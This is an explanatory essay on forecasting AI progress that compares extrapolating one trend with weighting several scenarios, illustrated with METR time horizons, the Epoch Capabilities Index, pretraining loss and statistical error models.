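# Forecasting AI progress: one smooth trend or a mixture of scenarios

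## What a single trend and a mixture of regimes each assume

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how capable AI systems will be at a future date, or when they will first have a particular ability. Governments, AI companies and safety researchers plan around these estimates. Some estimates come from expert surveys and prediction markets, others from data on how fast AI has improved. Forecasters use this data in two main ways. In single-trend extrapolation, they fit one curve to past data and extend it unchanged. In a scenario mixture, they set out several courses progress could take, give each a probability, and average their predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

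A recent case shows why the choice matters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published figures on how well the company's models predict unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the figures for 13 models. In this fit, prediction error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Five years at the old rate would lower the error by 0.11, and five years at the new rate would lower it by 0.78. Someone forecasting 2031 can extend the old slope, extend the new one, or give each some probability.

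That prediction error is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. It measures how badly a base model, which is a language model after its first stage of training, predicts unseen text, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure therefore leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning. Time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The evaluation organisation METR tracks it, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, to place models on one scale. Effective compute measures what goes into a model. It is training compute, the amount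 of calculation used in training, multiplied by the gains in efficiency from better algorithms and data.

### Extending one line

A trend is a regular relation between a measure and the calendar date. An exponential trend is one in which the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period of the same length. On an ordinary chart it curves upwards ever more steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis stands for an equal multiplication, it becomes a straight line:

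log₂ Q(t) = a + bt

Here Q is the quantity, t is time in years, a is the starting level, and b is the number of doublings a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, reports that time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That makes b about 1.7, which means time horizon multiplied by roughly 3.3 each year. To extrapolate, a forecaster keeps a and b fixed and puts in a later date. For ECI and pretraining loss, forecasters usually fit the straight line to the values themselves rather than to their logarithms.

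Models improve because companies spend more on chips, gather better data and find better methods, but the equation includes none of these causes. Anyone who extends the line assumes that these inputs will keep growing as before, or that new ones will replace those that run out. This is a demanding assumption, since the compute behind frontier models has grown about fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. Five more years at that pace would mean training runs between 1,000 and 7,800 times as large as today's, and enough chips, power stations and financing to support them.

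Efficiency gains could make up for part of a shortfall in compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or nearly a doubling every year on top of the growth in raw compute. The experiments were tiny by industry standards, so the figures are only a rough guide to gains at the frontier.

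*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models capability as the product of several S-curves, one for each underlying advance. Each curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The product keeps growing exponentially until the last curve passes its midpoint, then flattens unless a new breakthrough adds another curve. A chart of past progress could therefore look much the same whether growth is about to continue or stop.

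Someone who extends a capability trend also assumes that the relationship between compute and capabilities will stay the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that exponential growth in effective compute could yield exponential growth in capabilities, only linear growth, or anything in between.

### Regimes and their weights

A regime is a stretch of time in which one process, with one set of parameters, governs the pace of progress. The date at which the fitted trend changes its level or slope is a breakpoint. Single-trend extrapolation puts all the probability on the present regime lasting until the forecast date. A scenario mixture spreads it:

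p(y) = Σ wₖ pₖ(y)

Here y is the outcome being forecast, such as time horizon in 2031. For each regime k, pₖ(y) is the forecast if that regime occurs, and wₖ is the regime's probability, or weight. The weights add up to one.

One of the three departures from trend that come up most often is a jump, a sudden gain well above the line. The simplest kind is a level shift, after which progress continues at the old rate. For example, according to a comment under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, reinforcement learning had been catching up with pretraining in scale, and if the boost ended once it caught up, the lasting effect would be to bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

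Progress plateaus, or at least slows, when an input stops growing and nothing replaces it. The European think tank CFG lists compute, data, algorithms, capital and system design as inputs that could reach a limit, and stresses that scaling laws are empirical observations, not laws of nature.

Automation feedback is the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It could make growth superexponential, meaning the doubling time keeps shrinking, but *From AGI to ASI* adds that nobody yet knows at what point frictions would slow the loop.

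A set of scenarios becomes a mixture only when each scenario has a probability. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes five futures for policymakers to test their plans against, and says "They are not predictions." Its successor, *AI Scenarios 2030*, includes a "Take-Off" scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such narratives can be useful without probabilities, but no one can compute a median from them or score them afterwards.

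### A worked example

Suppose that some capability has been doubling every six months. A forecaster considers three regimes, with the following invented numbers.

| Regime | Weight | Expected doublings after one year | Expected doublings after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 0.6 | 2 | 10 |
| Slowdown | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Feedback | 0.2 | 2.5 | 20 |

Within each regime, the forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings at one year and 1.5 at five years. A second forecaster uses only the trend row, with the same standard deviations. The following results are converted from doublings back into multiples of today's level.

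| | Single trend | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| One year, median | 4 times | 4 times |
| One year, 80% range | 2.6 to 6.2 times | 2.4 to 6.8 times |
| Five years, median | about 1,000 times | about 1,000 times |
| Five years, 80% range | 270 to 3,900 times | 16 to 1,000,000 times |

The medians of the single trend and the mixture match at both dates because the slowdown and the feedback regime have equal weights and shift the forecast in opposite directions. The ranges barely differ after one year, but after five years the mixture's range extends from a modest improvement to a millionfold one.

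The variance of the mixture, the usual measure of its spread, shows where the extra width comes from:

Var(y) = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation within regime k, and μ is the mean of the whole mixture. The first sum is the uncertainty that would remain if the forecaster knew which regime was coming. The second is the uncertainty about which regime it will be. At one year the sums are 0.25 and 0.10, so uncertainty about the regime accounts for 29% of the variance. At five years they are 2.25 and 26.56, and its share is 92%. More data on the existing trend would then reduce the first sum but have little effect on the second, which is much larger.

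The between-regime share is not always so high. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and other groups for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for economic forecasts under each. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study reports that economists gave the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their overall forecast for annual US growth in 2050 was 2.5%, close to ordinary projections. In the rapid scenario it was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. The overall forecast falls well inside that range, so learning that AI progress would be rapid would still leave most of the uncertainty about growth unresolved. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

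The same arithmetic also applies when the forecasts come from different experts rather than different regimes. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts.

### A difference of degree

The two approaches overlap, since a mixture with all its weight on one regime is a single trend, and a single trend with an uncertain slope is a mixture of many slightly different lines. The choice between them matters more the further ahead the forecast reaches. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised estimates, compares the old doubling time of seven months with one of about 3.5 months for models released since 2024. After one year the two lines differ by a factor of about 3.3, and a forecaster with reasonable error bars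 might cover both. After five years they differ by a factor of about 380.

Widening the error bars on a single trend can only partly reproduce a mixture's forecast. To match the five-year spread in the worked example, the slope would have to be so uncertain that the one-year range ran from 1.5 to 10 times, far wider than the mixture's. Uncertainty about a constant slope grows in proportion to the horizon, while regimes can start out almost together and separate later, as they would with a feedback loop or a slow exhaustion of data. A level shift has its largest relative effect early. An extra year's worth of progress would double the expected number of doublings at one year but add only a fifth at five years.

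A mixture can also distort a forecast by leaving gaps between its regimes. The mixture above gives almost no probability to outcomes between 13 and 17 doublings, but only because the example uses three sharply separated regimes. In practice, slowdowns and feedback can have any strength, so a careful forecaster widens each regime's distribution until the gaps close.

### The case for each approach

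Much of the case for a single trend rests on how easily people find patterns. A straight line has two parameters, and anyone can check it against the next data point. Adding a bend adds parameters, so the line will nearly always fit past data better, whether or not anything has changed. When one forecaster proposed testing whether a bent line fitted METR's data better than a straight one, a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected that it always would, because the extra parameter can be adjusted to fit the latest point. Apparent breaks can also depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but a single straight line still fitted one of the four metrics best.

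Even a real break in the trend may have several possible explanations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit the earlier change to reinforcement learning and the later one to AI agents helping with research. nostalgebraist asks why the later change couldn't be the same reinforcement-learning speed-up, reaching Anthropic a year later. In that case Anthropic's progress has moved to a new, steady rate, whereas if agents are responsible it may keep accelerating. The data so far fit both explanations, so a forecaster who builds a mixture has to assign a probability to each. Those probabilities are partly judgement, and a mixture broad enough to cover every outcome is hard to prove wrong.

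The case for a mixture is that forecasters know things a single trend line leaves out. Compute cannot grow fivefold a year forever, because chips, electricity and capital are finite. There is also some direct evidence for feedback. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal information. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to 2027. Outsiders can do little to check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

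Such evidence can justify changing the weights even if it doesn't show which regime has begun. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example reads METR's assessment and moves 0.2 of the weight from the trend to feedback. The five-year median rises from about 1,000 to about 2,100 times today's level, and the probability of growth beyond 100,000 times rises from about 20% to 39%.

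## Choosing a measure of progress to extrapolate

The shape of a trend depends on the scale of the measure. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each model's time horizon is four times the previous model's. Suppose also that a model's odds of completing a one-hour task equal its horizon in hours, so that a four-hour horizon means odds of four to one, or 80%. The table shows five such models on three scales.

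| Year | Success rate on one-hour tasks | Time horizon | Doublings since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 3.75 minutes | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 15 minutes | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 hour | 4 |
| 3 | 80% | 4 hours | 6 |
| 4 | 94% | 16 hours | 8 |

Progress speeds up and then slows when measured in success rates, with yearly gains of 14, 30, 30 and 14 percentage points. It accelerates when measured in hours, with yearly gains growing from 11 minutes in the first year to 12 hours in the last. It follows a straight line when measured in doublings. The models rank in the same order on all three scales, and anyone can convert one scale into another.

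A change of scale that preserves the order of the models (a monotone transformation) can stretch some intervals more than others, and so can produce a breakpoint. If an index rises by one point a year, counting every point above five double makes the line bend upwards at five, although the models are the same.

Real models show the same effect. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The gain of about seven hours is larger than all the progress before it, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings. On the ECI, where Epoch AI gives the two models 150 and 155 points, the gain is about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

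Hours of human work, dollars and arithmetic operations are units whose meaning doesn't depend on a particular test or statistical model, and zero on these scales means none. Pretraining loss also has a natural unit, because it is calculated directly from the probabilities a model assigns to a text. A benchmark percentage is a real proportion, but only of the tasks the benchmark's designers chose. The size of an ECI point depends on the formula used to calculate it.

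Even with a meaningful unit, equal steps may not reflect equal gains in ability. In a January note on the limits of time horizon, METR (2026) accepts the argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI arrives, its predecessors' horizons must at some point grow superexponentially, even if their underlying ability improves steadily.

### How METR computes a time horizon

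METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The version used for most of 2026 starts from 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task has full instructions and clear criteria for automatic scoring.

METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task would take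 a new employee two hours, but someone familiar with the code might need much less.

Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR records success or failure. It fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. METR estimates h and β for each model. The graph of p against the logarithm of t is a logistic (S-shaped) curve. When t = h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. With a β of 1, as in the table above, it would be three hours.

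The last step is to regress the logarithm of h on the model's release date. If the fitted line rises by b doublings a year, the doubling time is 12/b months. As a rough check, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gives about four months for the full regression. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates enter only at this stage, so the earlier steps do not force the horizons to grow exponentially.

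A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, but its success can differ greatly from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

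### How much the analysis matters

In a March note, METR (2026) tested how much its modelling choices affect the horizons, with Opus 4.6 as the main example. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve changed the model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about two. Excluding METR's public tasks cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of that drop came from the model's high scores on a few machine-learning research tasks, which Anthropic said it had not used in training.

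In one test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved the model's record. Removing its occasional failures on very easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so the curve dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, and correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%.

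*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans when estimating the trend, which widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR does not do, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

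If all the human times are double their true values, all the horizons are too. The regression uses logarithms, so this moves every point up by the same amount and leaves the slope, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged. The slope changes only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, who finished them sooner than the others would have, so that a tenfold increase in true length was measured as eightfold. A measured doubling time of four months would then really be 3.6 months.

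ErnestScribbler had no data to test for that bias. METR argues that such errors matter little when task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But it concedes that it has no measured human times for most of the longer tasks, so it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### A flat stretch in the scale

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks to fit a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

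Nguyen and Fithian checked their models by fitting them to some families of tasks and predicting the results on others. The new models beat a version of METR's logistic model on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

Steady progress can look like a jump if difficulty barely rises over some range of task lengths. Suppose that difficulty rises by one unit each time the human time needed for a task doubles, except between two and 30 minutes, where it rises by one unit in total. An AI developer whose models gain one unit of ability every six months would take six months to get from two-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks. The next 15-fold increase, to seven and a half hours, would take almost two years.

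METR's published trend is less distorted than this example suggests. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line is therefore a good description of steady growth in ability on these tasks. Interpreting its future points as hours of human work is riskier, because the relation between time and difficulty may change for tasks longer than any in the suite.

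### When the tasks run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve so much of it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. In February, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours, as nearly saturated. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon.

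The logistic formula shows why the interval is so wide. With β at 0.6, a model with a horizon of 5.3 hours would complete 31% of 20-hour tasks, and a model with a horizon of 66 hours would complete 67%. If the suite had ten such tasks, chance alone would give the success rate a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so it would be hard to tell the two models apart from their results. Running the same tasks again adds little information, because an AI usually gets the same result each time. Its attempts at a task all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that Nguyen and Fithian calculate would occur if the attempts were independent.

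In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Kinniment and colleagues presented new tasks in November. Some take people far longer than the old ones and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But progress remained exponential on tasks that can be checked automatically.

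Adding new tasks extends a measure's range but can also shift its scale. A forecaster who combines old and new results may mistake the change of tasks for a change in AI progress. The usual safeguard is to test some of the same models on both the old and new suites. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it re-estimated 14 of 33 models, and the new time-horizon estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. Some of the other models were no longer available, so the oldest part of a trend can be impossible to remeasure.

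### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI avoids dependence on any single suite by drawing on many benchmarks. Its method is item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who have taken different tests. The basic formula is:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here, s is a model's score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together for all models and benchmarks. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as the benchmarks overlap enough to link the models. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

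A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 88%, one 20 points above scores 98%, and one 30 points above scores 99.8%. Each benchmark is therefore informative only over a limited range of capability. The ECI can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, but only if someone keeps making harder ones.

The size of an ECI point depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year among earlier, non-reasoning models. Doubling the size of every point would not change the ratio between these rates, but stretching only the upper part of the scale would, and so would change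 how much progress appears to have accelerated.

The ECI's trend also depends on its mix of benchmarks. The index will rise faster if new benchmarks focus on the skills that companies are training hardest. Unlike time horizon, the ECI isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time, so a forecast of 180 points has no practical meaning until someone works out what models at that level can do. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which METR used in its October assessment of the company.

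### What pretraining loss leaves out

Pretraining loss can be measured without benchmark tasks. Researchers give a base model unseen text and record the probability it assigns to each token, or word fragment, that comes next in the text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. If it falls by 0.1, their geometric mean rises by about 10%. The measure is precise and changes smoothly, but comparisons are valid only on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way.

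Loss can't fall forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect model. The lowest possible loss, or floor, is unknown, and the shape of the trend depends on it. Suppose loss falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and then to 0.6. If the floor is zero, the loss that models could still remove shrinks by 13% and then by 14%, an almost constant rate. If the floor is 0.5, it shrinks by a third and then by half, a clear acceleration.

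Loss also doesn't capture gains from letting a model think for longer or use tools, or from reinforcement learning, which can turn a base model into a reasoning model that solves much harder problems without changing the base model's loss. Loss can therefore diverge from capability indices, as it did in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast but the ECI had not accelerated comparably by August.

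### Compute as an input

Time horizon, the ECI and pretraining loss measure outputs, whereas training compute is an input. Training compute counts arithmetic operations, so a tenfold increase means the same thing in any year, and the measure never saturates. Forecasters can also check a compute trend against planned data centres and chip production, which they can't do with benchmark trends.

To forecast capabilities from compute, though, forecasters also need to know how ability depends on compute. If compute grows exactly fivefold a year for five years, it will increase by about 3.5 factors of ten. If each factor of ten adds somewhere between five and ten ECI points, the total gain will be between 17 and 35 points, a twofold uncertainty even though future compute is known exactly.

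Effective compute includes efficiency gains, but researchers need an output measure to estimate them. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, it is ten times as efficient at that loss. At a different loss, or on a coding benchmark, the gain may be larger or smaller. Patel and Han's 44-fold estimate comes from this kind of comparison, so effective compute avoids only some of the problems that affect benchmarks.

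Output measures have the advantage of counting improvements from every source, including reinforcement learning and better tools. But because they combine these sources, they can't show by themselves which one is responsible or whether it will last.

### Tests before extending a trend

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for measures that express AI ability in external units such as human time, and several also apply to other measures. One is whether the tasks represent the work that the forecast is about. METR once extrapolated to a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of working time. But all its tasks at the time were self-contained, while most month-long human projects involve collaboration, so the forecast date for reaching that horizon can't be read as the date when AI could replace a person's monthly output.

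The unit should also predict which tasks will be hard for AI. The time a task takes humans predicts this well on METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak relation for understanding video. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result by Mertens and colleagues across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Price may be no better a predictor, since OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs.

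The trend should change little under reasonable changes to the analysis, such as using different tasks, human completion times or fitted curves. METR's doubling time is much more stable under such changes than its individual time horizons, so a forecaster can rely on the slope while treating the latest horizon as uncertain by a factor of two or more.

The forecaster should also redraw the trend on at least one other defensible scale. An acceleration that appears in hours but not in doublings comes from the choice of scale. Agreement between measures is stronger evidence if they test different things. Epoch AI notes that the three metrics on which it found a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier, so they don't show that other abilities sped up.

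Finally, the measure needs enough range left to test the forecast. METR's March 2026 estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, 0.4 doublings below the suite's 16-hour limit. At one doubling every four months, that left less than two months of reliable range, too little to test even a one-year forecast.

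## Fitting one trend and stating how wrong it may be

To fit a trend, a forecaster takes the logarithm of the measure and finds the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared distances to the data points. The table shows such a fit for seven models that METR measured with the revised task suite of January 2026. The last column gives each model's distance from the fitted line.

| Model | Released | Time horizon in minutes | Doublings above or below the line |
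|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | −0.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | +0.2 |

The line rises by 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 131 days. METR's own fit for the period since 2023, which includes more models, gives the same doubling time. Extended to late December 2026, the line reaches 39 hours.

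Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of time horizons assumes that they grow exponentially. METR defends this assumption by comparing curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line through the horizons in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because the growth of horizons has shown no sign of slowing. Until it slows, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

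### Uncertainty about the line and about the next model

A confidence interval for the line shows how precisely the data fix its position. A prediction interval shows where a new model is likely to fall, so it must also include the scatter of individual models around the line:

Confidence: ŷ ± c·s·√(1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

Prediction: ŷ ± c·s·√(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

Here ŷ is the line's value at date t, s is the typical scatter around the line, n is the number of models, and t̄ is their average release date. S is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from t̄, and c sets the coverage. For an 80% interval with seven models, c is about 1.5.

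In the METR example, s is just under one doubling. For late December 2026, the 80% confidence interval is 15 to 100 hours and the 80% prediction interval is 10 to 150 hours. Someone forecasting how capable the best model will be needs the prediction interval. Hundreds of data points could make the confidence interval very narrow, but the scatter would still limit how narrow the prediction interval could get.

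Neither interval accounts for an error shared by all the points, such as ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in the human times. At this slope, an error that large would shift the estimated date when AI reaches a given true task length by about five months.

### When errors accumulate

Both formulas treat the models' distances from the line as independent, so knowing that one model is well above the line doesn't help predict where the next will fall. The distances in the table don't look independent, since after the first model, three in a row fall below the line and then three in a row fall above it. Seven points can't establish a pattern, but there is a good reason to expect one. A company that finds a better training method normally keeps using it, so its later models benefit too.

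Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replace the line with a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the measure, μ is the average change per year (the drift), and n(t) is a random shock. In a random walk, the gain from a good year is permanent, whereas in a regression a good year doesn't change the long-run line. A forecaster using a random walk therefore starts from the latest observation rather than the fitted line, and adds the average yearly change.

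The forecast error has two parts. One is the sum of the shocks that will arrive between now and the forecast date. The other comes from having estimated the drift from a limited record. Farmer and Lafond combine them in one formula for the expected squared error:

E[(error/K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, m is the number of most recent yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and K is the estimated standard deviation of those changes around their average. The τ term comes from future shocks and the τ²/m term from the error in the drift. The fraction in front accounts for K also being an estimate. The next table gives the square root of the result, which is the typical error as a multiple of K.

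| Years ahead | Drift from 5 yearly changes | Drift from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Most of the forecast error comes from future shocks at short range, and from error in the estimated drift once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

When the data follow a random walk, a regression understates both parts of the forecast error. It includes only one year's scatter at any forecast distance, even though shocks accumulate over time. It also makes the slope look more precise than it is. With yearly data, doubling the length of the record divides the regression's reported slope error by 2.8, but divides the error in a random walk's drift by only 1.4.

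### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. For each year in the record, they used only the previous six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

The errors grew the further ahead the forecasts went, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast improvement tended to be followed by another. Adding one autocorrelation parameter, with the same value for every technology, brought the predicted errors into line with the actual ones. But they chose that value (0.63) to match the errors, and the average estimated from the individual cost records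 was much lower, at about 0.25. At long range, costs also fell slightly more slowly than forecast, although the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

Some of these technologies went through clear breaks in trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model the breaks, but their results include the errors the breaks caused. They conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make trend forecasts useless. A single trend with realistic error bars can therefore cover many ordinary changes of pace, and a forecaster who adds regimes should expect changes outside that range.

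Extrapolating trends was easier in this test than it would be in a real forecast. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which technologies to leave out. AI researchers face a similar problem, since a benchmark attracts attention partly because scores on it have been rising.

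Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of price changes for solar panels, which averaged a fall of about 10% a year. Their central forecast continued that fall, but they also estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### The random walk applied to time horizons

AI companies don't release models at regular intervals, so applying the random walk to METR's data requires scaling each change by the time between releases. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, horizons rose by an average of 2.4 doublings a year. Continuing from Opus 4.5 at that rate gives a horizon of 33 hours in late December 2026. The standard deviation of the yearly change is about 1.5 doublings, and the 80% prediction interval runs from about 5 to 220 hours, compared with 10 to 150 hours for the regression.

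A yearly shock of 1.5 doublings is roughly in line with Farmer and Lafond's data, in which technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The standard deviation of the yearly change was roughly three quarters of the average improvement in their data, and it is a little under two thirds for the seven AI models. The comparison is loose because time horizon has grown about twice as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell, and DNA sequencing was the fastest-improving technology in their data.

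The random walk probably overstates the uncertainty. METR measures each horizon with error, and the model treats every error as a permanent change in ability. An overestimate for one AI will usually be followed by an apparent slowdown, so the yearly changes look more erratic than real progress is. The bottom of the interval is also impossible for the most important forecast, because Opus 4.5 had already reached a horizon of more than five hours and the record cannot fall when a weaker model comes out.

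### How the doubling time has changed

METR first estimated the doubling time at about seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) found a faster rate for 2025 alone. METR's January 2026 revision gave different rates for different starting dates, and in November Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Period covered | Doubling time |
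|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only | about 135 days (4.4 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | latest update | about 3.6 months |

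Whether progress sped up or slowed down between January and November depends on which January figure the forecaster chooses. The November rate is faster than METR's January estimate for the period since 2023 but slower than its estimate for the period since 2024.

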